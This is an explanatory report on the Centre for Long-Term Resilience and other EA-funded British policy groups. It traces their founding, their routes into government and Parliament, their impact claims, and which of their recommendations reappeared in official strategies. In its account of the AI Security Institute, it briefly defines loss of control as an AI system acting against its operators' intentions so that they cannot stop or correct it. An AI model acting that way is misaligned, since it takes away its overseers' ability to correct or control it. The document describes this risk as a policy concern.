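# The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and other effective-altruist-funded policy organisations in Britain: advice to government and routes into it

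## The organisations and the parts of government they advised

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a think tank in central London that advises the British government on extreme risks, its term for threats that could cause harm on a national or global scale, such as an engineered pandemic or a major AI failure. It is one of a small group of British organisations that try to bring research on catastrophes into the routine work of ministries and Parliament. Donors close to the effective altruism movement have funded much of their work.

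Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good, then fund that work or make careers of it. It took shape in and around Oxford in about 2010, and its first large cause was global poverty. Its members tend to judge a problem by how much is at stake, how few people already work on it, and how far extra effort would help.

Many of them also hold some form of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority. The rough argument is that people not yet born matter as much as people alive now, that there may be far more of them, and that what we do today can change how their lives go. Anyone who accepts this will worry a good deal about events that could end humanity or permanently cripple it. Many people who are not longtermists also worry about pandemics and AI, because a bad enough disaster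 would kill people alive now. CLTR mostly argues from this danger to the living, and likens resilience to an insurance policy.

"EA-funded" here means paid for in large part by donors or funds close to effective altruism, whatever the staff believe. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience says its thinking draws on "some of the ideas of effective altruism", chiefly the habit of choosing problems that are important, neglected and tractable. It also lists as influences academic work on existential risk, risk management in private companies, civil service reform, and a concern for the victims of disasters, which it classes as social justice.

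### From Alpenglow to CLTR

Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, both former civil servants, founded CLTR. Mercer had run external affairs at the Department for International Development, according to a biography from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Dannreuther had worked in seven departments, most recently the Cabinet Office. The Cambridge centre calls each of them a co-founder, while Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Angus Mercer*, the biography on CLTR's own site, lists him as "Founder". The difference may reflect when they became directors. Companies House's *Alpenglow Group Limited* lists Mercer as a director from 11 November 2019 and Dannreuther from 18 December 2020, though she could have worked for the organisation before joining its board.

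EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* notes that CLTR was first called Alpenglow, and the legal company still has that name. The name change is one reason sources give different founding dates, ranging from 2019 to 2021. Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited* records that the company registered on 11 November 2019 as a company limited by guarantee, a form that has members instead of shareholders and suits non-profits. TIME's 2023 profile of CLTR's head of AI policy gave the founding year as 2020. The company acquired a proper board that year, when Niel Bowerman, an AI policy specialist, joined in February and the researchers Jade Leung and Cassidy Nelson followed in March.

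The new name was in use by the spring of 2021, since EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), a list of grants for EA projects, includes an April payment to "The Centre for Long-Term Resilience". CLTR's first report, *Future Proof*, followed in June, so counting from either the public name or the first publication gives 2021. But Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Head of Risk Management Policy* (2021), a job advert that closed that September, refers to "our first two years", which suggests the earliest date, 2019. The organisation therefore seems to date from 2019, although an outsider would have recognised it as a think tank only from 2021.

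The same advert lists three subjects: the safe development of AI, pandemic preparedness, and how governments manage extreme risks in general. Within AI, CLTR has worked on unethical uses, systems that behave in unintended ways when the stakes are high, and wider effects on the economy and society. Its biosecurity work covers natural outbreaks, laboratory leaks, bioweapons and "dual-use" research, meaning advances that could be used to harm as well as to heal.

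CLTR's work on risk management deals with the machinery of government rather than any particular danger. CLTR wanted its new head of risk management to know how ministries assess extreme risks and which ministry is responsible for each one. The job advert also mentions the "three lines of defence", a private-sector model in which the managers who run an activity are responsible for its risks, a specialist team oversees them, and independent auditors check both. It also mentions the discount rate in the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to judging public spending. The rate sets how much less a benefit counts the later it arrives, so a high rate makes protection against a distant disaster look like poor value.

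One version of the EA Forum's entry on CLTR lists climate change as a focus alongside AI and biosecurity, but not risk management. CLTR now counts extreme climate impacts and nuclear weapons as extreme risks but places both outside its current work.

For its first two years CLTR was little more than its founders. In September 2021 it had just secured money for its first full-time staff beyond them, and planned to hire an operations manager and three heads of policy, one for each subject. *CLTR announces first two hires beyond the founding team*, Longterm Wiki's copy of CLTR's notice of 17 December 2021, names the first two hires. Jess Whittlestone, a Cambridge researcher, would lead on AI from March 2022. Gabriella Overödder, former executive director of Effective Altruism Sweden, would manage CLTR's growth from two people to six by summer 2022.

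By early 2023 CLTR also had a biosecurity policy manager and had published an annual report. By February 2024 Leung, Nelson and Bowerman had left the board, and a consultant and a foreign policy adviser had joined the two founders on it. CLTR has stayed small by the standards of London think tanks. In 2025 Endole still classed it as a "micro" company, with turnover under £1 million, though turnover is a rough guide to the size of an organisation that depends on grants.

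### The comparable bodies

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is the closest CLTR has to a sister organisation working on AI. It began in 2018 as a programme within the Future of Humanity Institute, philosopher Nick Bostrom's Oxford research centre, which studied humanity's long-run prospects and shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. GovAI left the university in 2021 to become an independent non-profit. It researches how governments and companies might govern advanced AI, and its fellowships bring in people early in their careers for a few months at a time. CLTR devotes more of its effort to advising officials directly, but the two organisations have always shared people. Leung, for example, helped to found GovAI and sat on CLTR's board.

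The parliamentary route ran through the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations. An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) is an informal club of MPs and peers with a shared interest. It has no powers and no public budget, so an outside body often supplies its secretariat, the staff who arrange meetings and draft papers. The Centre for Policy Foresight, a think tank on global catastrophic risks, did this for the Future Generations group. The group's *About the Secretariat* names two directors, Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon. Hilton had spent five years as a civil servant, working on nuclear safety and at the Treasury, and had founded Effective Altruism London. Baylon had worked on cybersecurity research at the insurer AXA and the think tank Chatham House. They said that they and the parliamentary members set the group's agenda, and that their funders did not. Many APPGs work this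 way, which gives their secretariats considerable room to shape the agenda.

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which played a key part in setting up the parliamentary group, is the oldest of these organisations. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started it in 2012 to study threats that could bring about human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. In a report to the EA Forum from about 2020, the centre listed three goals: understanding the risks, having an impact on them, and "field-building", which meant building a worldwide community of academics, technologists and policymakers. The policy bodies drew on that community for staff. Whittlestone came to CLTR from research posts at the centre and at a neighbouring Cambridge institute, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Mercer, Hilton and Baylon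 held seemingly unpaid associate titles at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk while they ran their own organisations.

The civil service also had networks for officials who wanted to choose their jobs by how much good they could do. Dannreuther co-founded one of them, HIPE (the High Impact Policy Engine), while still in government. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk describes it as a grassroots organisation that uses data and evidence to help civil servants maximise the impact of their careers. This closely resembles EA career advice, but such a network recruits people who already work in government. It can steer an official from one department to another without anyone moving between a think tank and government.

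*Future Proof* brought together people from all these small circles. It had eleven authors, including both founders of CLTR, Hilton from the parliamentary group, Whittlestone from Cambridge, and Leung and Markus Anderljung, who had both worked at GovAI.

### How an outsider reaches British policy

Several parts of the British government handle policy on extreme risks, and their roles are quite different. The Cabinet Office serves the prime minister and the cabinet, settles questions that cut across departments, and produces the National Security Risk Assessment, the classified ranking of serious risks to the UK. The National Risk Register is the public version of that assessment. The ranking matters to a body like CLTR because a listed risk is normally given a lead department that has to plan for it, while an unlisted risk can go for years without any department responsible for it.

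AI policy has belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) since February 2023, when Rishi Sunak's government formed the department from parts of two older ones. DSIT includes the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government set up in 2023 to study frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Its researchers test these models and study dangers including loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Outsiders can take a job at AISI or work with it without joining. It has invited researchers to apply for grants in two stages, and told applicants that their work could contribute to model testing and technical advice on policy.

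Parliament is easier to approach than the government but can offer less influence over policy. Select committees are groups of backbench MPs or peers who examine a department or a subject. A committee opens an inquiry with a call for evidence, to which anyone may reply in writing, then questions witnesses and publishes a report. The government customarily replies within two months and may reject every recommendation. Departments and public inquiries also ask for written evidence. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wrote to the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee in December 2022 about the update of the government's security strategy, and in February 2023 it publicised a submission to the Covid inquiry. A submission shows that an organisation tried to influence policy, but finding out whether anyone acted on it requires checking what the committee or department wrote afterwards.

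Special advisers offer a more direct route to a minister. Ministers choose them personally, and they may give party-political advice, which ordinary officials may not. They generally leave when the minister does. In law they are temporary civil servants, but the Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026), a think tank's annual review of how government works, covers them with ministers and Number 10 rather than in its civil service chapters. A friendly special adviser can get an outside organisation's paper read that week, but the organisation may lose the connection at the next reshuffle.

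A secondment is a temporary posting in which a person works for government while still employed by another organisation. Of the routes into government, it makes it hardest to separate advising the state from being part of it. CLTR calls its own version expert placement, and EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* includes "facilitating expert placements into government" among its methods. Departments get specialists they could not easily recruit at civil service pay, sometimes for free.

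### Timeline, 2019 to 2026

- November 2019: Alpenglow registered as a company, with Mercer as a director.
- March 2020: Britain entered its first Covid lockdown. Leung and Nelson joined Alpenglow's board in the same month.
- March 2021: Boris Johnson's government published the Integrated Review, its strategy for security, defence, development and foreign policy.
- June 2021: CLTR published *Future Proof* under its new name.
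- September 2021: The government published its National AI Strategy.
- December 2021: CLTR announced its first two hires.
- December 2022: The government published its Resilience Framework on the 19th, and CLTR responded two days later.
- February 2023: Sunak created DSIT.
- April 2023: The government announced the taskforce that became the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- November 2023: Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. TIME had reported before the summit that Whittlestone spent much of her time advising officials on the technical side of AI policy.
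- April 2024: Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute.
- July 2024: Labour won the general election, which ended fourteen years of Conservative-led government.
- February 2025: The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute.
- December 2026: Institute for Government's *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* took up what Andy Burnham's government could do about the risks of AI. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, urged Britain to use its G20 presidency to secure global guardrails against loss of control, and warned that it would need the United States and China on board.

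CLTR and similar organisations had hoped for much of what is on that list, but they may not have brought it about. The remaining questions are who moved between these organisations and government, which of their ideas officials took up, and whether a job at one of them is a good way into policy for someone starting out. The influence of their ideas is the hardest to trace, because it depends on what would have happened without them, and the pandemic and ChatGPT were pushing officials in the same direction during these years.

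## The organisations' own accounts of how they advise government

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) gave its plainest description of its daily work in a log for March to May 2024, near the end of Rishi Sunak's government. CLTR's *Our Work* covers policy briefs, comments on drafts, evidence to Parliament and meetings with politicians. CLTR wrote that much of its staff's work consisted of workshops, briefings and reports for the government.

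DSIT was the main department for CLTR's AI work. CLTR had written it a brief on risk governance in frontier AI companies, meaning roughly who is responsible for spotting dangers and who can overrule a product team. CLTR hoped the brief would inform future regulation and improve companies' practices in the meantime. It was making final edits and planned to publish it soon. CLTR staff were also advising several DSIT teams on how to regulate frontier AI.

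The Cabinet Office received six commentaries on its draft assessments of chronic risks, which are problems that gradually harm a country over years, such as antibiotic resistance. CLTR's AI and biosecurity staff both contributed to them. Comments on a draft can matter a good deal because a draft is easier to change than a published document. Their influence is hard to trace, since hardly anyone outside the department can compare the draft with the final version.

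CLTR sent written evidence to the Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, for its inquiry into the government's use of AI. It recommended clearer responsibilities and a system for reporting incidents. It gave written and then oral evidence to the Lords Science and Technology Committee's inquiry into engineering biology. Before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, CLTR took part in a roundtable with the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, and one of her junior ministers. It also commented on the interim version of the international scientific report on AI safety that governments had commissioned for the summits.

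The rest was mostly publishing. CLTR put out a brief on AI and disinformation, with ten findings and three recommendations, and a paper on the misuse of AI tools for biology. In the paper, CLTR explained why it preferred risk assessments, which consider how someone might misuse the tools and with what results, to evaluations, which test what the tools can do. It also placed an article in the New Statesman and a letter in the Financial Times.

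CLTR also met Labour representatives, and recommended that government manage risk using the "three lines" model it had mentioned in its 2021 job advert. Labour was far ahead in the polls and took office in July, so the meetings let CLTR make its case before the new ministers had departments to run.

### Work that officials asked for

CLTR rarely recorded who started each piece of work, so a reader has to infer it. The Lords committee must have invited CLTR to give oral evidence, because committees choose their witnesses. The Cabinet Office presumably sent CLTR the draft risk assessments, and a minister's office normally decides who attends a roundtable. Submitting written evidence or publishing an article in the New Statesman requires no invitation from government or Parliament.

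CLTR described the DSIT brief as "for" the department, which might mean that officials commissioned it or only that CLTR wrote it with them in mind. The Labour meetings are just as ambiguous.

Whether officials asked for the advice matters for judging its influence. A request shows that they trust the adviser, but officials who ask for comments on a draft have already decided to write about the subject, so the adviser can usually change only the details. Unsolicited work could have a bigger effect by putting a new subject on the agenda, but I expect most of it to have no noticeable effect.

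CLTR had worked in much the same way in earlier years. On 22 September 2022, about two weeks after Liz Truss became prime minister, it released three sets of policy proposals, one for each of its subjects. Four days later it published Whittlestone's response to the government's paper on regulating AI, and in November she co-wrote evidence on AI governance for a Commons committee. Having proposals ready let a very small team respond whenever a department or committee took up a subject.

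Timing the advice was harder. Prospect's *The woman preparing the UK for extreme risks* (2022), a profile of Dannreuther dated 8 December, describes two CLTR staff working out what to contribute next to the government's resilience strategy, which the magazine expected "in the coming months". The government published its Resilience Framework eleven days later. The magazine alone may have misjudged the date, but if CLTR did too, two of its staff were planning advice on a document that officials had almost finished.

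### CLTR's theory of change

A theory of change is the set of steps by which an organisation expects to achieve its goal. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) begins its own with the claim that urgent political business constantly pulls policymakers away from long-term problems. On its *About* page, the think tank offers to be the "extra hands" that government lacks and promises practical steps that officials can take.

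Longterm Wiki's copy of CLTR's home page gives five ways of helping:

- explaining extreme risks to decision-makers and the public
- giving expert advice and "red-teaming" policy decisions, which means looking for their flaws as an opponent would
- bringing people from different sectors together
- developing and arguing for recommendations and better systems of risk management
- sharing specialist knowledge, partly through expert placements

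If this works, departments adopt better policies and Britain becomes safer. CLTR also hopes for a larger effect abroad. It sees Britain as a test-bed for policies other countries might copy, a host for international talks, and an ally that the United States and the European Union will listen to. Much of the case for funding a London think tank to reduce global risks depends on this effect abroad, which is the step CLTR controls least.

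The theory also assumes that officials mainly lack time and expertise. That is plausible for a technical subject such as how to assess a chronic risk, but a better brief won't do much where ministers understand a proposal and don't want to pay for it, or fear that it will drive AI companies away.

### The parliamentary group, five years on

The APPG for Future Generations tried to work through MPs and peers. Sam Hilton, one of the people who ran it, wrote impact reports in 2020 and 2021, and later wrote a retrospective checking whether the policy changes they described had lasted to December 2025.

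The group dates from 2017. Hilton and Baylon took over the secretariat after its previous staff chose them in late 2018, with about £30,000 to start. Membership rose from 23 parliamentarians in March 2019 to 100 in January 2021. Joining an APPG costs a parliamentarian very little, so the rise is better evidence of access than of influence, but it is still a lot of growth for an organisation of this size:

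| Period | Secretariat | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 to January 2021 | Hilton four days a week and Baylon one, plus a full-time junior from April 2020 | A report on risk management, an inquiry into long-term policymaking, a Future Generations Bill |
| February 2021 to March 2022 | Hilton and Baylon one day a week each, plus the junior | A campaign for the bill, and a plan to check new bills for long-term effects |
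| April to October 2022 | Baylon one day a week, Hilton half a day | A foresight paper with the UN Development Programme |
| About November 2022 to January 2024 | Baylon full time | Scenarios for Ukraine in 2040 |
| January 2024 to October 2025 | Nobody | None |

Hilton's main claim is that the group helped to bring about a House of Lords select committee on risk management, which the Lords confirmed in April 2020. This is plausible because peers can propose subjects for one-off committees, and senior members choose among the proposals, so an APPG with peers in it had a real chance of getting its subject considered. But April 2020 was the second month of the first Covid lockdown, when risk planning needed little advocacy. The group deserves more credit if its members were pressing for the committee before the pandemic.

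Hilton also lists the government's March 2021 promise to review how it assessed risk, and the Scottish government's May 2021 plans for a Future Generations Commissioner. By December 2025 Hilton judged that Britain had made incremental changes to how it handled extreme risks, and noted that officials might have done more out of public view. Scotland still had no commissioner, and Hilton thought it somewhat unlikely to get one. Baylon's success, a cross-party group on strategic foresight in Ukraine's parliament, had lasted most visibly. The group was still active and held a joint event with the APPG that month.

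Money was short for most of this time. Hilton tried to raise enough to expand, mainly for policy research, and failed. In February 2021 Hilton took another job and cut back to one day a week. When a family emergency took Baylon to the United States in early 2024, the group had no steady income to pay for cover. It lost its registration that March and didn't run events again until November 2025. Its inquiry into long-term policymaking, for which the staff had interviewed senior decision-makers, reached only a near-final draft.

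Hilton remains proud of the work but has several regrets. The group might have achieved more by asking for specific policies on specific risks instead of better government in general. It also changed direction when its staff changed. Hilton cared about pandemics and national risk management, while Baylon's background was in defence and foresight. Hilton suspects that for a while EA-aligned funders were paying for work that didn't closely match their interests, and regrets not warning them more clearly.

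Hilton had also expected the group's gains to fade once it stopped pushing, but found that other organisations had taken over the follow-up. That makes the policies more likely to last, but it weakens the case that the group was essential, because some of the organisations that continued the work might otherwise have started it.

In the impact reports, Hilton had at least tried to deal with this problem by scoring each policy change for its importance, the group's share of the credit, and the difference the group had made compared with what would have happened anyway. The last two can differ, because an organisation may do half the work on a reform that someone else would have secured a year later. The scores are one insider's estimates, but a funder can see from them what the group is claiming. Hilton thinks most EA policy organisations report their impact very poorly, often by counting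 meetings and press mentions as if these were results.

### ControlAI's public campaign

ControlAI tries to persuade the same MPs and peers much more publicly. It is a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, which it defines as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. Its staff write to lawmakers they have never met, brief them on the risk of human extinction, and ask them to support a public statement. Its funding sources are unclear, so on present evidence it doesn't belong with the EA-funded bodies.

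In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025), a policy adviser at ControlAI, reports that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. MPs had three to five staff, who spent much of their time on constituency business. She usually began with the 2023 statement in which AI scientists and company heads called extinction risk a global priority, and showed the list of signatories, because the word of a stranger from a campaign group wouldn't be enough to make the claim credible.

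She put little weight on politeness, since parliamentarians seldom tell visitors that a meeting was a waste of time. She looked instead for actions, such as an introduction to a colleague or an offer to sponsor an event. A third of the lawmakers agreed to support the statement, even though the staffers and MPs who saw it first had predicted nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

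The numbers have since grown. Andrea Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026) put the share at about half of the UK lawmakers briefed. It also counted more than 110 supporters and two debates in the House of Lords, achieved with a team of fewer than 15 people. ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, now reports more than 125 supporters, including Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister. Ahmed's *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026) gave the same total in July.

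Anyone can check these counts, unlike CLTR's log, because ControlAI publishes the names. But it is easy to read too much into them. "UK lawmakers" includes members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, so 125 is about 7% of the total. Lawmakers who accept a briefing are probably more open to the message than those who ignore the email. And according to García Martínez, the early supporters acknowledged the extinction risk and called for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems, which is much less than the prohibition ControlAI wants.

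ControlAI argues for doing this openly because it creates common knowledge, meaning that people know about a problem and also know that others know. García Martínez (2026), in *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, argues that research seldom reaches politicians by itself, because they have no time to look for technical papers and technology companies' lobbyists already have their attention. When a lawmaker signs publicly, colleagues learn that the lawmaker takes the danger seriously, which makes it easier for the next one to sign. García Martínez was arguing mainly with researchers, but the point also applies to advisers who work privately, since a private briefing may convince an official without anyone else finding out.

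The weakness of the public approach is that somebody still has to work out what the government should do. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing by García Martínez to ask what a single lawmaker could do, and she now raises practical steps much earlier in her briefings. Miotti described 2026 as the year for turning momentum into concrete policy, so ControlAI had not yet done so in Britain. By then, a supporter had tabled an amendment on superintelligence to a cybersecurity bill.

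The two approaches have lately moved closer together. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving away part of their wealth, made a grant to CLTR in early 2026 for public opinion polling and press work. The charity's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) explains that political support for Britain's AI safety institutions had weakened, and that CLTR was building a newsroom and coordinating the messages of like-minded organisations to defend those institutions. This looks like a partial concession to ControlAI's view, because on this account AISI, which expertise had helped to build, would need public support to survive.

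### Founders Pledge's evaluation

CLTR has published annual reports since August 2022, when it released Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Annual Report 2021*. The handiest list of the successes credited to it, though, comes from a donor's adviser. In August 2023 Founders Pledge recommended CLTR to its members in a short profile, Founders Pledge's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* (2023), which credits the think tank with a "proven track record" and with contributing to several policy changes:

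- The Ministry of Defence's AI strategy mentioned AI as a potential extreme risk and proposed safety measures.
- The 2023 Biological Security Strategy drew on CLTR's expertise and contacts.
- The National Security Risk Assessment began to look five years ahead instead of two.
- The government started a separate exercise to identify chronic risks.

The last of these fits the 2024 log well, since by then CLTR was commenting on the drafts that such an exercise would produce, and so had evidently kept its access.

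Founders Pledge considered the problem CLTR worked on, its activities, its record, and its plan to use more money to grow from nine people to fifteen by 2025. It wrote most about why British policy matters, saying that Britain has diplomatic weight, leading AI companies have offices in London, and other countries might copy what Britain does. These are reasons to want influence over the British government, but they don't show that CLTR had any.

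In its profile of CLTR, Founders Pledge names no official, minister or rival organisation that it consulted, and does not estimate what would have happened without CLTR. The profile's evidence that the defence and biosecurity strategies adopted CLTR's recommendations is two posts on CLTR's own website, according to the links preserved in Longterm Wiki's copy. The Cabinet Office had also held a public call for evidence on the biosecurity strategy, so many other groups could truthfully say that they had contributed too.

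Founders Pledge may have examined CLTR more closely in private. It recommended CLTR again in 2024, as one of four organisations it had recently evaluated. *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* notes that Tom Barnes, who wrote the accompanying research, had been on secondment to the British government as an AI policy expert that year. Barnes could have seen how officials used outside advice, which few donors see. But Founders Pledge belongs to the same small circle as CLTR, so its judgement is not independent, and it has since become one of CLTR's funders.

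Larger funders face the same difficulty. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience General Support* records a recommended grant of £4 million over three years, and anyone deciding on such a sum has to learn about CLTR's work largely from CLTR. Its claims about activity and access are probably sound, because officials could easily contradict a false claim to have commented on their drafts. It is harder to establish whether CLTR's advice changed policy. CLTR knows what advice it sent and what the government later published, but it seldom sees how the government reached its decisions, and its funders see even less of that process.

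Hilton wants funders to demand follow-ups after five and ten years. These would show which promises ministers had quietly dropped, but someone would have to ask the officials who drafted a policy why it changed in the first place.

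## Government texts: which recommendations reappeared in official strategies

Anyone can compare CLTR's public proposals with what the government later published, which is a more direct check than CLTR's own account. The best starting point is its first report, *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), which made nineteen recommendations on biological threats, AI, risk management and research, and urged ministers to act on them within twelve months. Toby Ord, the lead author from outside CLTR, was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. He had written *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's survival, and had advised Number 10 and the Cabinet Office.

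Ten of the nineteen recommendations had cost estimates, which came to about £53 million a year plus a one-off £3 million prize. Of the annual sum, £35 million would have given researchers free computing power for AI safety and other socially useful work. Most of the rest would have paid for small teams of officials and experts. This is very little money for a spending review, so cost alone doesn't explain why ministers didn't adopt some of the recommendations.

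The government had several chances to adopt the recommendations. It published a National AI Strategy in September 2021. In March 2022 the Cabinet Office replied to a House of Lords inquiry in *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks*. The Ministry of Defence issued a Defence AI Strategy in June 2022. The Resilience Framework came out in December 2022, the Biological Security Strategy in June 2023, and the Chronic Risks Analysis in July 2025. Officials also issued narrower guidance on DNA orders and on military AI in late 2024.

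In the table, a close match means the government adopted much the same measure, a partial match means it pursued the same aim in a weaker or different way, and a distant match means it did something only loosely related.

| Recommendation in *Future Proof* | Later official text | Date | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure and monitor progress in AI | National AI Strategy: a promise of more precise and timely monitoring | September 2021 | Fairly close |
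| Bring technical AI experts into government through a fellowship scheme | National AI Strategy: a promise to evaluate government's technical expertise | September 2021 | Partial |
| Free computing power for AI safety and other useful research | National AI Strategy: a promise to review Britain's computing needs | September 2021 | Partial |
| Keep AI out of nuclear command and control | Defence AI Strategy: a promise of human political control | June 2022 | Partial |
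| Change the definition of lethal autonomous weapons | Policy statement published with the Defence AI Strategy | June 2022 | Partial |
| A Defence Software Safety Authority | Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, with no new authority | November 2024 | Distant |
| A Chief Risk Officer with a central office | Resilience Framework: a Head of Resilience | December 2022 | Partial |
| An independent National Extreme Risks Institute | None | | None |
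| Reform of the National Security Risk Assessment | Response to the Lords, then the Chronic Risks Analysis | March 2022, July 2025 | Partial |
| A permanent "red team" to run disaster scenarios | Response to the Lords: a revived programme of exercises | March 2022 | Distant |
| A lower discount rate in the Green Book | Response to the Lords: general support for investing in resilience | March 2022 | None |
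| A Biosecurity Leadership Council | Biological Security Strategy | June 2023 | Close |
| One body responsible for all biological threats | Biological Security Strategy: one lead minister | June 2023 | Partial |
| Screening of all DNA synthesis | Voluntary screening guidance | October 2024 | Partial |
| A prize for identifying unknown pathogens by sequencing | None | | None |
| A treaty on risks to humanity's future, and international spending targets | None | | None |

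The proposals that did worst would have given outsiders power over ministers or changed how the Treasury values the future. Even at £1 million a year, an endowed institute with access to secret papers and a duty to criticise departments threatens budgets and authority in a way that a new advisory council or a promise to monitor AI does not.

### The Lords inquiry and the Chief Risk Officer

In October 2020 the House of Lords appointed a committee on risk assessment and risk planning, which the APPG for Future Generations claims to have helped bring about. Ord sent the committee a plan, *Three lines of defence*, dated 27 January 2021, five months before *Future Proof* appeared. *Three lines of defence* adapted the private-sector model that CLTR later mentioned in its job advert.

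The first line was eight units inside departments, each with two to six civil servants who would be responsible for particular extreme risks. One of the units, in the business department, would deal with AI. The second line was a Deputy National Security Adviser for extreme risks, with an office of eleven including the adviser, who would hold the departments to account. The third line was a legally independent institute with a staff of thirteen, which would audit the government's work and advise on it.

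Ord justified this by estimating a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could never recover. He put the risk from AI that did not share human goals at about one in ten, and the risk from engineered pandemics at about one in thirty. He called these rough personal estimates and warned that other experts would differ.

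He also wrote that philanthropists might contribute around £5 million, and that about twenty experts had expressed interest in leading or working in the new bodies. If ministers had agreed, the people who designed the system could have helped to staff it and private donors could have paid for part of the state's risk management, a much closer role in government than think tanks usually have.

By June 2021 the proposal for a Deputy National Security Adviser had become one for a Chief Risk Officer. *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a House of Lords committee report published that December, also recommended a Government Chief Risk Officer, who would head an Office for Preparedness and Resilience outside the ministries. The office would set standards, audit the government's preparations and keep a library of lessons from past emergencies. The committee proposed giving one body much of the work that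 Ord had divided between his second and third lines of defence.

Despite the similarity, the committee could have reached its proposal without Ord. In the passage leading to the recommendation, it cited Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, Tim Stone of the Nuclear Industry Association, and Brian Collins of the National Preparedness Commission. All of them wanted some independent person or body to put pressure on the government. Chief risk officers are common in large companies, and the Treasury's guidance on managing risk, the Orange Book, already described the three lines of defence.

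However, *Future Proof* and the committee had several people in common. Committee members Martin Rees and Des Browne wrote endorsements for *Future Proof*, as did Letwin and Toby Harris, who both gave oral evidence to the committee. Cassidy Nelson and Piers Millett, who contributed to the biosecurity chapter, were also witnesses. Replying to a later debate, the minister Baroness Neville-Rolfe described the committee's report as "fathered—or perhaps grandfathered" by Rees (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, 2023).

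Browne was a visiting researcher at the Cambridge centre that Rees co-founded, and both of CLTR's founders were affiliated with it too. These ties are good evidence that a circle of people concerned with extreme risks influenced the inquiry. They are weaker evidence of CLTR's own influence, because Rees and Browne could have pressed the same ideas even if CLTR had not existed.

The government then responded to the committee, mostly cautiously. It accepted nine of the thirty recommendations outright, agreed with eighteen "in principle" and rejected two. It left the last, a change of name for the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, to a separate review. The proposal for a Chief Risk Officer was among those accepted "in principle". Cabinet Office officials promised to consider the post further once two other inquiries had finished, but worried that it might make the people already responsible for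 each risk less accountable.

The Resilience Framework provided for a Head of Resilience instead. In the January debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), a peer described the role as overseeing departments' emergency planning and improving work across government. Neville-Rolfe added that the Cabinet Office had created a resilience directorate and a separate unit for COBRA, the government's crisis committee. Ord and colleagues had wanted an officer who could assign risks to ministers and hold them to account for their plans, so the Head of Resilience does part of that job with less power.

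The committee took evidence on AI as one of its case studies but left it out of all thirty recommendations. According to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate, one peer gave artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, as an example of a risk that Britain had assessed and planned for badly. The 2022 resilience documents did little to address this.

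### How far ahead the risk assessment looks

Founders Pledge credited CLTR with helping to extend the time horizon of the National Security Risk Assessment from two years to five. In its March 2022 response, the Cabinet Office agreed to assess risks up to five years ahead where it could, and later public versions of the assessment did so. Malicious risks, such as terrorist attacks, were still assessed over two years because officials thought the uncertainty beyond that was too great.

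Neither *Future Proof* nor Ord's evidence proposes a five-year horizon. The closest either comes is to criticise the assessment for tending to exclude future and low-probability risks, and to propose examining how vulnerable the country was to each risk. CLTR may have pressed for a five-year horizon in private or in another submission, but many others pressed for it too.

The House of Lords committee had asked for risks to be assessed over five years, plus a fifteen-year assessment for chronic risks, unlikely risks and the most serious ones. Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, had told it, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, defended the two-year period, saying officials could describe a risk in more detail if they didn't look too far ahead. The Royal Academy of Engineering also reviewed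 the method at the government's request. According to the Cabinet Office, several hundred people contributed to the wider review, including officials, scientists, academics and local emergency planners.

The 2017 edition of the National Risk Register had already rated the chance of a pandemic over the next five years, so the reform partly restored an earlier practice. An official who remembered that edition could have proposed the five-year period without a think tank's advice.

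The change probably matters less for extreme risks than one might expect from its prominence. If Ord's one-in-six risk were spread evenly over the century, the chance of catastrophe would be about 0.4% in any two years and 0.9% in any five, and a planner could rank either well below floods. A longer window helps most with risks that are growing quickly, for which the fifteen-year assessment would have been more useful. In January 2023 Neville-Rolfe accepted that the main focus was on the next five years, according to Parallel Parliament, but offered to discuss this further with the peer who had raised it.

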